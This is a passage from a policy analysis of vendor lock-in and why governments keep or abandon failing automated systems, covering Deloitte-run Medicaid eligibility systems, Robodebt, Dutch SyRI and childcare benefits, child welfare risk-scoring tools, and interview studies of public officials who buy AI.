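Deloitte already had a long record in the related business of eligibility systems, which states use to decide who qualifies for food aid, cash assistance and Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people with low incomes or disabilities. Twenty-five states have awarded Deloitte contracts for these systems, worth at least $6 billion, according to KFF Health News' *Errors in Deloitte-Run Medicaid Systems Can Cost Millions*.

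Tennessee hired Deloitte in 2016, after cancelling a contract with Northrop Grumman because of chronic delays. The state could cancel because nobody's benefits depended on the new system yet. Deloitte's replacement went live in 2019. For several months it did not consistently load data such as people's disability status, and it put some people into the wrong households, so renewal notices went to the wrong addresses, according to StateScoop's *Automated Medicaid system contributed to thousands losing health care coverage*. In August 2024 a federal judge ruled that Tennessee had broken the Medicaid Act, the Americans with Disabilities Act and the Constitution. He wrote that the system "is flawed, and TennCare [the state's Medicaid programme] knows that it is flawed". Deloitte was not a defendant. KFF Health News put the company's Tennessee contract at $823 million in 2024 and $1.12 billion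 in 2026.

Michigan has paid Deloitte under contracts worth roughly $768 million since 2006 to build and run Bridges, the state's eligibility system. *A Deloitte-Run System Denied Medicaid Benefits for Michigan’s Disabled* (Pradhan, Liss and Wells, July 2026) reported that Bridges had denied coverage to some disabled people and moved others into plans that covered little. Marie Noon, who has a rare form of arthritis, qualified through a programme for disabled people who work. Her lawyer believes Bridges did not register her disability, so it applied the wrong income formula and found that she earned too much. She paid for her medicines for months until the state approved her in January.

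Other disabled people ended up in a plan that covers only family planning and related services. Michigan denied any such problem until the reporters produced a 2024 email in which a lobbyist for mental health providers warned a senior official about it. The state then said it had changed the system in January 2025 so that staff could not approve that plan before checking every other option, but insisted that the change was "not to correct system errors".

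How often this happens is unclear. Noon's lawyer said her organisation received perhaps two or three calls a month about denials from the same programme, and many people who lose coverage never call a lawyer. Michigan's enrolment in the category that includes disabled people fell by 10% over about four years, a drop the state attributes partly to reviews that resumed after the pandemic. Deloitte said it had found "no system anomalies causing routine denials of Medicaid for people with disabilities".

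### How charges for changes slow repairs

To alter one of these systems, a state usually submits a change request. Deloitte estimates the hours, the two sides negotiate, and the work counts against a yearly cap on hours or updates. If the request exceeds the cap, the state has to either amend the contract and pay more or postpone other work.

Florida shows how this limits what a state can fix. In 2023, about a month after two advocacy groups sued the state over letters that did not explain why people were losing Medicaid, officials asked Deloitte what it would take to rewrite them. Deloitte estimated 28,000 hours, more than twice the 12,600 that Florida sets aside each year. It later offered a narrower version for 12,000 hours. If those came out of the yearly allowance, Florida would have had 600 hours left for everything else. A Deloitte manager acknowledged in court that extra hours mean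 more revenue for the company.

In Kentucky, Beverly Likens lost her Medicaid coverage in June 2023, and a fault then blocked her new application. A lawyer got her reinstated quickly, but the state needed ten months to fix the fault. The change request took more than 3,500 hours and cost $522,455, or just under $150 an hour. Texas had 45 temporary workarounds in use in 2023, one of them nearly 14 years old.

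Deloitte says it repairs defects at no extra charge and that change requests cover other work, such as new policies. The evidence partly supports this. When Florida's system cut off new mothers after two months instead of twelve, Deloitte fixed one cause without billing the state, although its manager denied that it was a defect. Tennessee likewise said it does not pay to correct vendor errors. It attributed the rise in its ceiling for change orders, from $103.6 million to $417 million in four years, to modernisation and new federal rules.

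The dispute is therefore about who decides what counts as a defect. Kentucky's officials called the fault in Likens's case a "limitation of the system". If so, the state had to pay for a repair that a dissatisfied customer might have expected for free. Hold-up theory predicts such bargaining because no rival can bid for the repair. Deloitte's free repairs in Florida are evidence against the strongest version of the theory.

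Colorado negotiated harder with Deloitte, but problems with its notices continued. Auditors found errors in 67% of the notices they sampled in 2020. The state's Medicaid chief said she had to hold the vendor accountable, and Deloitte gave the state a $5 million credit towards further work. The penalty was therefore a discount, as with New York's service credits. In 2023 auditors found problems in 90% of the notices, KFF Health News reported in 2024. Colorado has since said that it rewrote most of the letters.

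### Few other suppliers

Deloitte's main competitors in this market are Accenture and Optum. Matt Salo, former head of the national association of state Medicaid directors, said the companies hold the expertise and are "running circles around the state capacity". In Michigan, a 2010 state audit found that Deloitte had not taught state staff what they needed to know to run Bridges themselves. The state now says it can operate and maintain the system on its own, according to NPR's *Deloitte-run systems denied Medicaid to disabled people*. If so, Michigan depends less on Deloitte than it used to, and its current $197.4 million contract, which runs to 2030, is more of a free choice.

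A vendor that performs poorly in one state can still win contracts in another. In 2017 an audit for Rhode Island's governor found that a system Deloitte had delivered did not work effectively. When Arkansas officials were considering Deloitte, they asked about Rhode Island, and the company replied that it did not believe it had needed a formal corrective plan for any such project in the previous five years. Arkansas then gave Deloitte a $345 million contract.

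Deloitte tells states that they benefit from its work elsewhere, but Kenneth Smith, the executive in charge of this business, has said that a change request in one state probably has nothing to do with another. Both claims can be true when systems share some parts, as Tennessee's and Georgia's do. A state that hires Deloitte therefore gets a supplier with national experience, but not necessarily the repairs that other states have already paid for.

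The federal government pays 90% of the cost of developing a Medicaid eligibility system and 75% of the cost of running one. A state would pay only a tenth of the cost of developing a replacement, so price alone is a weak explanation for keeping the old system. The federal share also gives states little reason to haggle over the price of changes. The larger obstacles are probably the years of work, the risk of cutting off people's coverage during the move, and the fear that the next system would be no better. KFF Health News focused on Deloitte, so its findings do not show whether Accenture or Optum would do better.

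States also have a reason to keep their current vendors for now. A 2025 federal law requires them to check more people's work and income, with major Medicaid changes starting in late 2026. A state that changed vendors this year would be moving its records and rewriting its rules at the same time.

More broadly, Smith argues that states own these systems and decide how they work. Deloitte's spokesperson adds that any large system will have faults at some point, but that millions of people receive benefits through it every day. Some members of Congress blame the states for not holding their vendors to account. KFF Health News' *Florida’s Deloitte-Run Computer System Cut Off New Moms Entitled to Medicaid* quotes Representative Lloyd Doggett as saying that contractors are "rewarded with more billing hours" as errors accumulate.

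### Indiana and IBM

Indiana did end a contract early. In December 2006 Governor Mitch Daniels's administration signed a ten-year deal worth about $1.3 billion for IBM to modernise how the state handled applications for Medicaid, food stamps and cash aid. Call centres and online forms largely replaced local caseworkers. Applicants waited on hold, and when documents went missing, the state cut people off for failing to cooperate. Daniels announced in October 2009 that the state was ending the contract.

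He had championed the project himself, so the case counts against escalation of commitment as an explanation. Leaving was also easier for Indiana than for Michigan, because only 59 of Indiana's 92 counties had moved to the new process and the rest still worked the old way. The state dropped IBM, the lead vendor, and brought back more face-to-face contact. It also took over several of IBM's subcontractors, including Affiliated Computer Services, which had done much of the work, and kept many of the same people.

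The state and IBM sued each other in 2010. In 2012 a trial judge said that "neither party deserves to win this case" and awarded IBM about $52 million. The Indiana Supreme Court ruled in 2016 that IBM had materially breached the contract. In 2017 another judge set the state's damages at $128 million, or about $78 million after subtracting what the state owed IBM, and the Indiana Supreme Court upheld the award in 2019. Indiana won, but only after nine years in court, and for four of those years it owed IBM money under the standing judgment. An official elsewhere considering termination for default would have learned from this to let the contract expire instead.

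### Governments with no vendor to protect

Vendors and switching costs cannot be the whole explanation, because governments have also defended systems they ran themselves. Australia's Robodebt scheme averaged income as Michigan's system did. From mid-2016, it took people's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over fortnights, and demanded repayment if the result did not match what they had told the benefits agency. Private firms collected some of the debts, but no company owned the method.

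Government lawyers warned in 2014 that debts based on averaging would probably be unlawful. In 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled against the method several times. The government kept using it and did not appeal. An appeal might have set a public precedent. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, days before it conceded a test case in the Federal Court. A judge later found that the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. The royal commission that reported in 2023 called the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

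The Dutch government's System Risk Indication (SyRI) combined data such as work, housing, debt and benefit records to pick out addresses for fraud investigators. Its legal basis dates from 2014. In 2019 the newspaper *de Volkskrant* reported that it had not yet caught any fraudsters. In February 2020 a court in The Hague held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, partly because outsiders could not check how the system worked. The government did not appeal.

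In the childcare benefits scandal, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and often reclaimed years of benefits over small errors. From 2013 it used a model that learned from past cases to choose which applications to check, and not having Dutch citizenship raised an applicant's risk score. In 2017 one of the authority's own legal advisers urged it to compensate a group of parents, and the national ombudsman criticised its methods. The authority resisted for about two more years. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

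| Practice or system | Ran | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| MiDAS's automatic fraud findings | October 2013 to August 2015 | The agency's director, after warnings from staff |
| Robodebt's averaging | Mid-2016 to November 2019 | The government, facing defeat in court |
| SyRI | 2014 to February 2020 | A court ruling |
| Dutch childcare clawbacks | Mid-2000s to 2019 | Press, parliament and lawyers |
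| MiDAS as a platform | October 2013 to November 2026 | Replacement by a new vendor |

All three government-run practices lasted longer than the automatic findings that FAST's software produced for Michigan. Each government could have ended its practice with an order, as Michigan did, so lock-in cannot explain the delay. Officials who do not want to admit an error can keep a system going for years without a vendor's help. Lock-in better explains why Michigan kept MiDAS for eleven years after stopping the automatic findings, when its own director wanted a different system.

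But money may have mattered as much as pride. Australia's government had budgeted for more than A$1 billion in savings from its debt checks. Michigan recovered $63 million in overpayments in its first quarter using MiDAS, up from $31 million the quarter before. Unlike a gunshot detection system, which costs a city money every year, a fraud system can appear to pay for itself until someone checks whether the debts are real.

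## Child welfare: risk scores for families

A child protection hotline can run without risk-scoring software, because a person takes each call and decides what to do about it, and the score is one more thing for that person to consider. If switching costs explain why agencies keep failing systems, child welfare agencies should be much quicker to drop their tools than Michigan was to drop MiDAS.

### What a risk score predicts

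When someone reports a family, a hotline worker decides whether to screen the report in, which sends an investigator to the family, or to screen it out. Since August 2016, workers in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, Pennsylvania, have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help them decide. According to a research review by the county's human services department (Allegheny County DHS 2024), the tool estimates the probability that a judge will order a child's removal from home within two years of the report. It converts that probability into a score from 1 to 20.

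Researchers built the first version of the score from nearly 77,000 reports made between 2010 and 2014, using about 800 pieces of information per report. The score uses birth, Medicaid, mental health, substance abuse, jail and probation records, according to an Associated Press investigation. Families who rely on public services leave more of these records than families who pay for private care.

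The score predicts whether a child will be removed from home, which is not a direct measure of abuse. Removal depends partly on what investigators and judges do, so if they have removed children from some kinds of families too readily, the tool will learn to predict removal more often for similar families. The first version also predicted whether someone would report the child again. The county dropped that part because a high score could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect.

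Pennsylvania requires an investigation of every report of physical or sexual abuse, so the tool affects only the other roughly four-fifths of reports, which concern problems such as neglect, truancy and parents' drug use. For these, the worker usually sees the score. But if the score is 18 or more and a child under 16 lives in the home, the worker sees a "high-risk protocol" label instead, and the software selects an investigation by default. If the score is 12 or less and every child is at least seven, the default is to screen the report out. Supervisors can override both defaults. Investigators never see the score.

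### Illinois and Hackney

Illinois used Rapid Safety Feedback, a tool from the Florida nonprofit Eckerd Connects and its for-profit partner Mindshare Technology. The tool scored children from 1 to 100 when someone alleged abuse. In December 2017 the director of the state's child welfare agency, Beverly Walker, told the Chicago Tribune that she was ending the $366,000 programme because "it didn't seem to be predicting much".

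Gizmodo reported that the tool had given 4,100 children a 90% probability of death or serious injury within two years, and 369 a 100% probability. If those figures had been accurate, about 3,700 of the 4,100 would have died or been seriously injured, which is hard to believe. The tool also did not flag two toddlers who died after repeated allegations of abuse. Those two cases alone prove little, since any tool will miss some deaths, but a tool that flags thousands of children and still misses such cases gives caseworkers little help in deciding whom to visit first.

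Eckerd Connects stood by its model and blamed the state's data, which it said Illinois had admitted contained multiple errors. The agency's next steps suggest that the data was partly to blame. The Associated Press (2017) reported that Illinois planned to change how it indexed and linked its investigations, and considered seeking a law to let it keep records of unproven allegations.

Walker had also inherited an embarrassing deal from her predecessor, George Sheldon, who had worked with Eckerd in Florida. In July 2017, two inspectors general found that the agency had wrongly classified the deal as a grant instead of a no-bid contract, Sunshine State News reported. Escalation theory predicts that a successor will drop what a predecessor defended, and Walker did drop the tool. But the scandal had already made it easy to give up, whatever she thought of its predictions.

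Eckerd said it was still working with agencies elsewhere in the country. It is unclear whether those agencies later dropped the tool, and outsiders may need to file public records requests to find out. Beryl Lipton's request to Louisiana's child welfare agency is posted on MuckRock as *Predictive analytics at family agencies (featuring Eckerd Rapid Safety Feedback)*.

Hackney, a London borough, ended a similar project in 2019. Hackney Citizen's *Town Hall drops pilot programme profiling families without their knowledge* (2019) reported that the council had paid the data company Xantura £361,400 over four years, including £91,400 from an innovation grant, to pilot the Early Help Profiling System. The system combined records such as school exclusions, domestic abuse and youth offending to alert social workers to families who might need help. The council said that it had found less data than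 it expected, that the data's quality varied, and that the results did not justify more spending.

The alerts identified seven children whom the council had not known about. According to Hackney Citizen's *Hackney Council pays £360k to data firm whose software profiles troubled families*, a Hackney official had argued that the software could pay for itself by keeping a few children out of care, which cost about £50,000 a year per child. At that rate, the council would have broken even by keeping seven children out of care for a year each. But the council ran the alerts alongside its normal work and did not act on them, so the pilot could not have saved any money. According to one report, 80% of the alerts were valid, but a valid alert is of little use if social workers already know the family.

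Hackney had also hidden the profiling from families, and at first withheld the list of data sources because Xantura considered it commercially sensitive. Critics objected to the secrecy, but the council said it stopped the profiling because of poor data.

Thurrock, a council in Essex that also used Xantura, made the opposite choice. By late 2019 it had spent four years using the company's software to predict which children were at risk of abuse. In 2018 it had agreed to extend the software to other problems, which brought the budget to £1.14 million, according to Thurrock Nub News' *Removing the human judgment of social workers and council employees* (2019). Thurrock may have had better records or looked less closely at the results.

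### Oregon's own tool

Oregon's own researchers built the state's Safety at Screening Tool, using Allegheny's as a model, so there was no vendor to drop. The state started with 11 hotline workers in December 2018 and had trained about 90% of its screeners by mid-2019, according to Oregon DHS's *Safety at Screening Research Brief*. The tool used only child welfare records, and its scores were advisory.

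Oregon's child welfare risk tool gave each child two scores from 1 to 4, the state's Department of Human Services explained in 2019. One estimated the chance that the child would be removed from home if the state investigated, and the other estimated the chance of a later investigation if it did not. The researchers trained two models because an investigation can itself change what happens to a child. Records of investigated children are therefore a poor guide to what happens to children who are not investigated.

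The researchers tested the removal score on past reports about 144,166 children. About 55% of the children with the highest score were removed from home within two years, compared with 1% of those with the lowest. Screeners had sent investigators to about 7,350 of the 21,625 lowest-scoring children, though only 216 of the 21,625 were later removed. So screeners could have spared many families an investigation.

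Oregon also adjusted the tool to reduce racial bias by setting a separate cut-off for each racial group. The removal model had wrongly labelled 34% of children in one group as high risk, compared with 15% in the least affected group. After the adjustment, these rates ranged from 20% to 27%. Accuracy fell only from 81% to 79%, but the overall false alarm rate rose from 17% to 21% because the adjustment raised the rate for some groups while lowering it for another.

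On 19 May 2022 the agency emailed staff that they would stop using the tool at the end of June, to reduce disparities in which families the agency investigated. Twenty days earlier, the Associated Press had reported that the Allegheny tool had flagged a disproportionate number of Black children. Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon had then questioned the state about racial bias (Ho and Burke, 2022, *Oregon dropping AI tool used to help decide child abuse cases*).

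This looks like the pattern Johnson and colleagues found in 40 campaigns against algorithms, where outside criticism usually came before the decision to abandon a system. But Oregon had been developing a replacement since 2020, according to Oregon DHS's *Oregon Child Abuse Hotline Annual Report 2024*. The new system, Structured Decision Making, guides workers through legal definitions and examples instead of predicting what will happen to a child. Workers began using it in August 2022.

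The news story therefore cannot have caused the replacement, although it may have affected the timing of the announcement or the reasons the state gave. A spokesman said the old tool was incompatible with the new process, and declined to describe any disparities behind the decision. Journalists had documented a failure in Pennsylvania's tool, not Oregon's. If both changes happened on schedule, Oregon's hotline had neither system for at least a month.

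Nobody can say whether Oregon's new process is better. Allegheny's review cites California research in which a predictive model identified high-risk children better than a Structured Decision Making tool did. Of the children the model rated as very high risk, 74.9% later entered foster care, compared with 50.3% of those rated very high risk by the Structured Decision Making tool. But that tool assessed family risk, while Oregon's version helps decide whether a report meets the legal threshold for an investigation. Emily Putnam-Hornstein, one of the researchers who made the comparison, had also helped build Allegheny's tool.

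Oregon paused a second algorithm, meant to help decide when foster children could go home, because of inadequate data. In April 2025 the state's Department of Human Services told lawmakers that its researchers were still refining the algorithm (Oregon DHS (2025)).

### Whether Allegheny's tool makes decisions less fair

WHYY's *An algorithm that screens for child neglect raises concerns* reports that the Associated Press investigation relied on research from Carnegie Mellon University. In its first years, the tool flagged nearly a third of the Black children reported for "mandatory" investigation, but under 21% of the white children, according to a summary by the US National Criminal Justice Association. Workers disagreed with the scores about a third of the time.

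The county called the research "hypothetical" because workers could always override the tool. It also sent the researchers updated data two days before the story ran. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeated the analysis with that data and reached the same main result, that the tool on its own would have made more racially unequal decisions than workers made while using it.

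That is a good reason never to let the tool decide alone, but the county had never let it. Whether to keep the tool depends on how workers who use it compare with workers who don't, which three studies have examined. The county commissioned one from Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince of Stanford University, who compared about 31,000 children reported before the tool with about 20,000 reported after a later version came in. Katherine Rittenhouse and colleagues also studied Allegheny. They used abuse reports, which the tool does not affect, to account for other changes over time. The third study, *Better Together?* (2025), by Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills, was a randomised trial of a similar tool in Larimer County, Colorado, where chance determined which families' reports came with a score.

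| Reduction in the gap between Black and white children | Stanford, Allegheny | Rittenhouse and colleagues, Allegheny | Randomised trial, Larimer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigations | 32% (not significant) | 46% | 50% |
| Cases opened after investigation | 92% | 91% | not reported |
| Removals from home | 100% (not significant) | 73% | not reported |
| Hospital visits for injuries | not reported | not reported | 56% |

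All three point the same way, though the county's own evidence is weaker than these percentages suggest. The Stanford figure for removals, which would mean the gap had vanished, was not statistically significant, so it could be partly due to chance. Most of the period after the tool's introduction also fell during the COVID-19 pandemic. Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024) reports that the share of investigated children whose cases the county opened for services fell by 20%, but acknowledges that it fell almost as much for abuse reports, where the tool played no part. The first Stanford evaluation, summarised in Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019), found that accuracy might have fallen slightly on one measure.

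Two of Rittenhouse's co-authors, Putnam-Hornstein and Rhema Vaithianathan, had helped develop the tool. Their study found that, among the highest-scoring reports, the gap in investigation rates between Black and white children fell from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points. The Larimer trial is the best evidence because it was randomised and also found that the tool reduced harm to children. But Larimer is a different county with a different workforce, so its results may not carry over.

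A smaller racial gap does not prove that the county investigates the right families. By the county's figures, before the tool, workers screened out about one in four of the highest-risk reports and screened in almost half of the lowest-risk ones. But the county used the model's own scores to classify the reports by risk, so the comparison is valid only if those scores were accurate.

### How much workers use the scores

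During the tool's first year, a fault in Allegheny's software showed some workers the wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues, found that these workers' decisions matched the correct scores more closely than the ones they saw. The county took this as evidence that staff use the tool without relying on it too much. The finding also suggests that workers often had enough information to judge the risk without a correct score. Even so, their decisions tracked the risk of removal more closely after the county introduced the tool than before.

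An earlier study that the county cites found that supervisors had overridden about a quarter of the "mandatory" investigations. In later interviews, some screeners said they felt pressure to follow the scores, and staff did not know how the tool weighed their data. A few reran it with slightly different information to find out.

Caseworkers elsewhere also appear to make limited use of such scores. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) draws on verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores, ignored those in the middle, and seldom changed a decision to fit the score. When they disagreed with a score, they did not object to algorithms on principle but argued that this one put too much weight on a family's history and did not account for the context.

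A tool that changes few decisions does little good or harm, so an agency can keep it or drop it with little consequence. Any harm is also hard to trace. Allegheny does not let families see their scores, and the Associated Press could not identify any family that the tool had recommended for a mandatory investigation. By contrast, people whom MiDAS accused received a bill that they could take to a lawyer. Allegheny therefore bears only a small share of any harm its tool causes.

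The county has faced one serious outside challenge since 2022. In January 2023, the US Justice Department was examining whether the tool could discriminate against families with disabilities, according to WESA's *Child welfare algorithm used by Allegheny County DHS faces Justice Department scrutiny* (2023). No outcome appears to be public. In October 2026, the county's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* web page still described the score as part of how staff decide whether to investigate.

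### Comparing the four

| | Illinois | Oregon | Allegheny | Hackney |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who built it | Nonprofit and a company | State researchers | University team, after a 2014 tender | Company |
| Stage | In use | Statewide | Countywide | Pilot |
| Cost or funding | $366,000 | Built in-house | Partly funded by foundations | £361,400 |
| Weight in decisions | No binding rule reported | Advisory | Advisory, with defaults at both ends | None during the pilot |
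| Fallback | Staff judgment and better records | New screening guide | Staff judgment | Usual social work |
| Reason for stopping | Poor predictions | Racial equity and a new process | Still in use | Poor data |

The three agencies that stopped using risk scores avoided the disruption that made Michigan wait to replace MiDAS. Oregon gave staff about six weeks' notice, whereas Michigan took years to replace its software. The important difference seems to be whether other work depends on the software. Hotline workers could go back to judging reports themselves, and Michigan was also able to end MiDAS's automatic fraud findings with a simple order.

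Whether an agency built or bought its tool seems to matter less. Oregon dropped a tool it had built itself, and Illinois and Hackney dropped tools they had bought. Illinois and Hackney both had poor data, which another vendor could not have fixed, so it made sense for them to stop predicting risk instead of switching vendors.

Lock-in is a weaker explanation for Allegheny County's continued use of its tool. The county runs the tool on its own data warehouse, and its hotline operated without any assessment tool before 2016, so the county could stop using the scores without a replacement. It may still depend on the university team for updates, since it is unclear from the county's published description who owns the model.

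The county's decision to keep its tool also meets the test of reasonableness better than the New York police's decision to keep their gunshot sensors. The county paid for outside evaluations, published them and gave data to researchers, including some who criticised it. The evidence it gathered favours keeping the tool, though less strongly than the county claims. In its 2024 review, the county wrote that the concerns of parents, lawyers and social workers in one study "did not appear justified". That is too strong, because the main local evidence on the tool comes from before-and-after comparisons.

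Escalation of commitment could still partly explain why the county kept the tool. Erin Dalton, who helped pioneer it, was running the department when the Associated Press criticised the tool, and the county has since helped other jurisdictions that were considering similar ones. An official in that position has a reputation to protect, which could influence the decision. This explanation would be less likely if a successor reviewed the same evidence and kept the tool.

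Four cases are too few to separate these causes, particularly since the two vendor-supplied tools were also inexpensive and ran on poor data. Journalists also chose to cover these cases, and agencies that quietly kept or dropped a tool would have attracted less attention. By 2022 the American Civil Liberties Union had counted at least 11 US child welfare agencies using algorithmic tools.

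## Interviews with the officials who buy and oversee AI

When Oregon's child welfare agency dropped its risk-scoring tool, a spokesman declined to describe any disparities behind the decision. Officials may speak more freely to researchers who promise not to name them. Several teams have interviewed people who buy, manage or use AI in government. The interviewees describe things that press releases usually leave out, such as what went wrong first and who had the power to refuse a purchase.

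### What the researchers asked

Johnson and colleagues interviewed 19 employees from seven cities between December 2023 and June 2024. They found the cities through professional contacts, partly because officials can be wary of academics they do not know. Sixteen of the 19 worked in IT or innovation departments, and none worked for a police force or a benefits agency, so the study mostly records the views of people who review technology for a whole city. The police chiefs and programme directors who decided whether to keep systems in New York, Denver or Michigan might have given different reasons.

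Two researchers labeled passages in each transcript, and the team grouped the 305 labels into themes. This is a standard way to find patterns in conversations, but it does not produce reliable counts. The researchers asked employees to describe a typical purchase, its difficulties and what happened if a system went wrong. They had no prepared question about ending a contract, so employees talked about leaving a vendor only if the conversation happened to go there. Six employees, for example, described trouble switching off AI features in software their cities needed, but the other 13 may have had the same trouble and not mentioned it.

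### Contracts that officials came to regret

Three employees regretted the terms their cities had agreed to before trying a system, because the harms appeared only once it was running. Cities often did not renegotiate afterwards. In one city, staff struggling to reach a vendor learned that their contract entitled them to at most five support calls.

Agencies would have needed to ask better questions to get better terms, because vendors seldom volunteered basic facts. One city bought a chatbot service without considering that it might give wrong answers. An employee said inaccuracy was "not part of the conversation" with the vendor. One department did ask vendors for performance figures, but its privacy manager said the department did not know which figures were good enough. Some vendors were more open. One explained the limits of its autonomous drones, which helped the city avoid flying them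 where they would be inaccurate.

The GovAI Coalition wrote the AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open questions that many local governments now send to vendors. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) scored 39 completed forms. Vendors did best at explaining what their products were for. But 21 forms gave no performance results, and 18 of those named a measure without reporting a number. None of the vendors that reported results had tested their products on public data, so buyers could not easily compare the products.

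The coalition publishes completed forms in a searchable registry. Kuehnert and colleagues interviewed nine vendors, some of whom treated the form as advertising. One wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" that saw it. Vendors may disclose more in private, where competitors cannot read their answers.

These gaps also matter years later, when an agency decides whether to renew a contract. To apply the switching rule, the agency needs to estimate how much harm a rival's product would do, and most of these forms would not help with that. The agency may also have no promised accuracy figure to hold its current vendor to.

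Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that the form works better as the start of a conversation than as an evaluation. One official said a vendor had answered as best it could because it "felt safe in the relationship". A trusting relationship may well bring better information, but the agency would have to rebuild it with a new vendor.

### AI that nobody is tracking

An agency cannot withdraw a system it does not know it has. One employee told Johnson and colleagues that, as far as they knew, their city had never bought anything related to AI, although their colleagues said that it had. Purchases below the cost threshold are one cause, and gifts are another. When Palantir gave New Orleans its policing software, key officials and council members did not know that the arrangement existed, according to Tech Policy Press' *Want Accountable AI in Government?*

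Vendors also add AI to software that agencies already use. Kawakami, Coston and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 leaders, developers and frontline staff at three US agencies for *Studying Up Public Sector AI*. Officials in one city said vendors often added AI features in routine updates without telling them, and one of the officials' projects was to list where the city was using AI. Because nobody decides to buy these features, nobody sets a standard for them or a date to review them.

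The study probably missed some of the worst cases. The researchers approached 19 agencies that were using, had considered or had stopped using AI tools, and only three took part. Agencies with an embarrassing failure may have been more likely to decline.

### Who can say no

Whether officials could refuse a bad deal depended partly on how much authority they had within their own government. In one city studied by Johnson and colleagues, the council had made AI reviews mandatory. When a vendor told the city's IT director that basic information about its model's performance was "proprietary", she rejected the product. In other cities, reviewers could only advise, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendor had not met the city's standards. New York's comptroller also could not block the renewal of the gunshot contract.

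Once a city was using a product, the difficulty of replacing it mattered more. One city stopped paying for Zoom because staff were uncomfortable with its AI notetaker. Cities could not do the same with enterprise software, which a whole organisation works in, even when the vendor added unwanted AI features. This pattern is consistent with switching costs, because the complaints were similar and only the difficulty of leaving differed. It is the clearest evidence of lock-in from the interviews, although an unwanted feature is much less serious than a false fraud accusation.

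Kawakami and colleagues heard about a more worrying fault in software that rates the condition of roads. A city council member noticed that it was steering investment towards some of the city's wealthiest neighbourhoods. When the department asked for an explanation, the vendor refused because the information was proprietary. The vendor used its position to avoid explaining the software, rather than to charge more as hold-up theory describes. Officials there doubted that stricter contracts would solve the problem, since a vendor that disliked the terms could sell to somebody else. They also worried that relying on outside suppliers for too long would give a vendor "a lock with the city".

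A single leader can also stop a tool. One agency developed a risk score to help staff screen reports of child maltreatment but never used it because a director objected. The manager of the team that built it said the director belonged to a minority, had been a teenage parent, and had asked what the tool would have done to their own family when child services became involved. The manager thought it would have rated the family very low risk.

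The researchers heard the director's reasons only from someone who had lost the argument, and the director may have had other reasons. Interviews can show what reasons officials give, but not whether those reasons decided the matter. Records can sometimes settle the question. In Oregon, they showed that work on a replacement tool began before the critical news story. The interview studies keep agencies anonymous, so outsiders cannot check officials' accounts against records.

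Leaders also misjudged their staff's objections. Leaders and developers told Kawakami and colleagues that frontline workers distrusted AI because they feared for their jobs or did not understand it. Frontline workers gave other reasons. One said that a tool was only as good as the data staff entered, and that leaders underestimated the work this took. Another said that colleagues in a pilot had run the tool without really judging its results, perhaps because they were short of time or did not want to insult its developers.

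Only two frontline workers and two frontline leaders took part, so it is unclear how common these problems are. But Hackney also gave poor data as the reason for dropping its family profiling system. A leader who treats such warnings as fear of technology may keep a failing tool too long.

### Who checks the system after launch

Johnson and colleagues found that vendors often provided no evaluations once a system was running. In one city that used gunshot detection, the vendor neither shared results nor explained how to assess the system, so staff developed their own measures. Four of the 19 employees described evaluating systems themselves, while seven thought that monitoring and audits were the vendor's job. Some pointed out that a company has little reason to report results that make it look bad. When accountability is this diffuse, faults go unnoticed if the agency waits for the vendor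 to report them and the vendor doesn't.

Lawyers may make agencies more cautious about producing evidence. Some leaders and developers told Kawakami and colleagues that attorneys had advised them against building new decision tools, because the information the tools produced might be used against the agency in a lawsuit. An evaluation that found a fault could be used the same way.

English councils have similar trouble. *Spending wisely* (Machirori and Studman, 2024), a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, drew on interviews with 29 people in 19 organisations and a workshop with 17 participants. It found that councils relied on vendors to evaluate their own products, which let the vendors "mark their own homework". Participants said councils had no clear way to seek redress if a product did not work as intended. Some said buyers who had not planned for problems could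 be locked into contracts that might not deliver.

Councils also did not tell one another when they decided to stop using AI products. Some vendors took advantage of this by exaggerating how widely and successfully other councils used their products. Participants said the lack of shared information also made councils more cautious about adopting AI, because they feared it would fail.

The evidence for each of these claims is thin. Machirori and Studman call their research small, they do not report how many people held each view, and their participants included suppliers, regulators and academics as well as officials. In *Responsibly buying AI*, the Local Government Association, which represents councils, used their paper and its own survey to argue that staff need more help writing contract clauses for tracking a product's actual impact.

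### Federal purchases and the end of SoKat

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal spending for Congress, so it could read contracts as well as interview officials. For *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), it interviewed officials at the departments of Defense, Homeland Security, Veterans Affairs and Commerce, and at the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing. It also examined 13 AI purchases, drawn from all of these agencies except Commerce, and read 44 contracts and agreements. It chose the 13 purchases for variety, so the results do not show how common any finding is across the government.

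All five agencies reported six kinds of difficulty:

- Experts were scarce. A team at Veterans Affairs struggled to set criteria for choosing among bidders.
- Agencies were unsure what rights to demand over data and software. Disaster officials could not share a tool's output with state partners because they had not secured the right to do so.
- Purchasing was slow. Some contracts take two years to award.
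- Requirements were vague. Maven, a military programme that searches images for potential targets, began without clear ones, so officials could not hold vendors to account for weekly work.
- Testing was hard. Federal standards officials said that well-defined, universal tests for AI do not exist yet.
- Prices were hard to understand. One proposal for targeting software would have cost the Army more than $500 million a year in licences, and it said no.

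None of the six is about leaving a vendor, although an agency without rights over its data would find leaving harder. The staff running Maven wrote performance requirements into later contracts, much as New York's police did in 2021. The Maven staff also gave several vendors small contracts before committing to larger ones, which keeps competitors available and makes any one vendor cheaper to replace.

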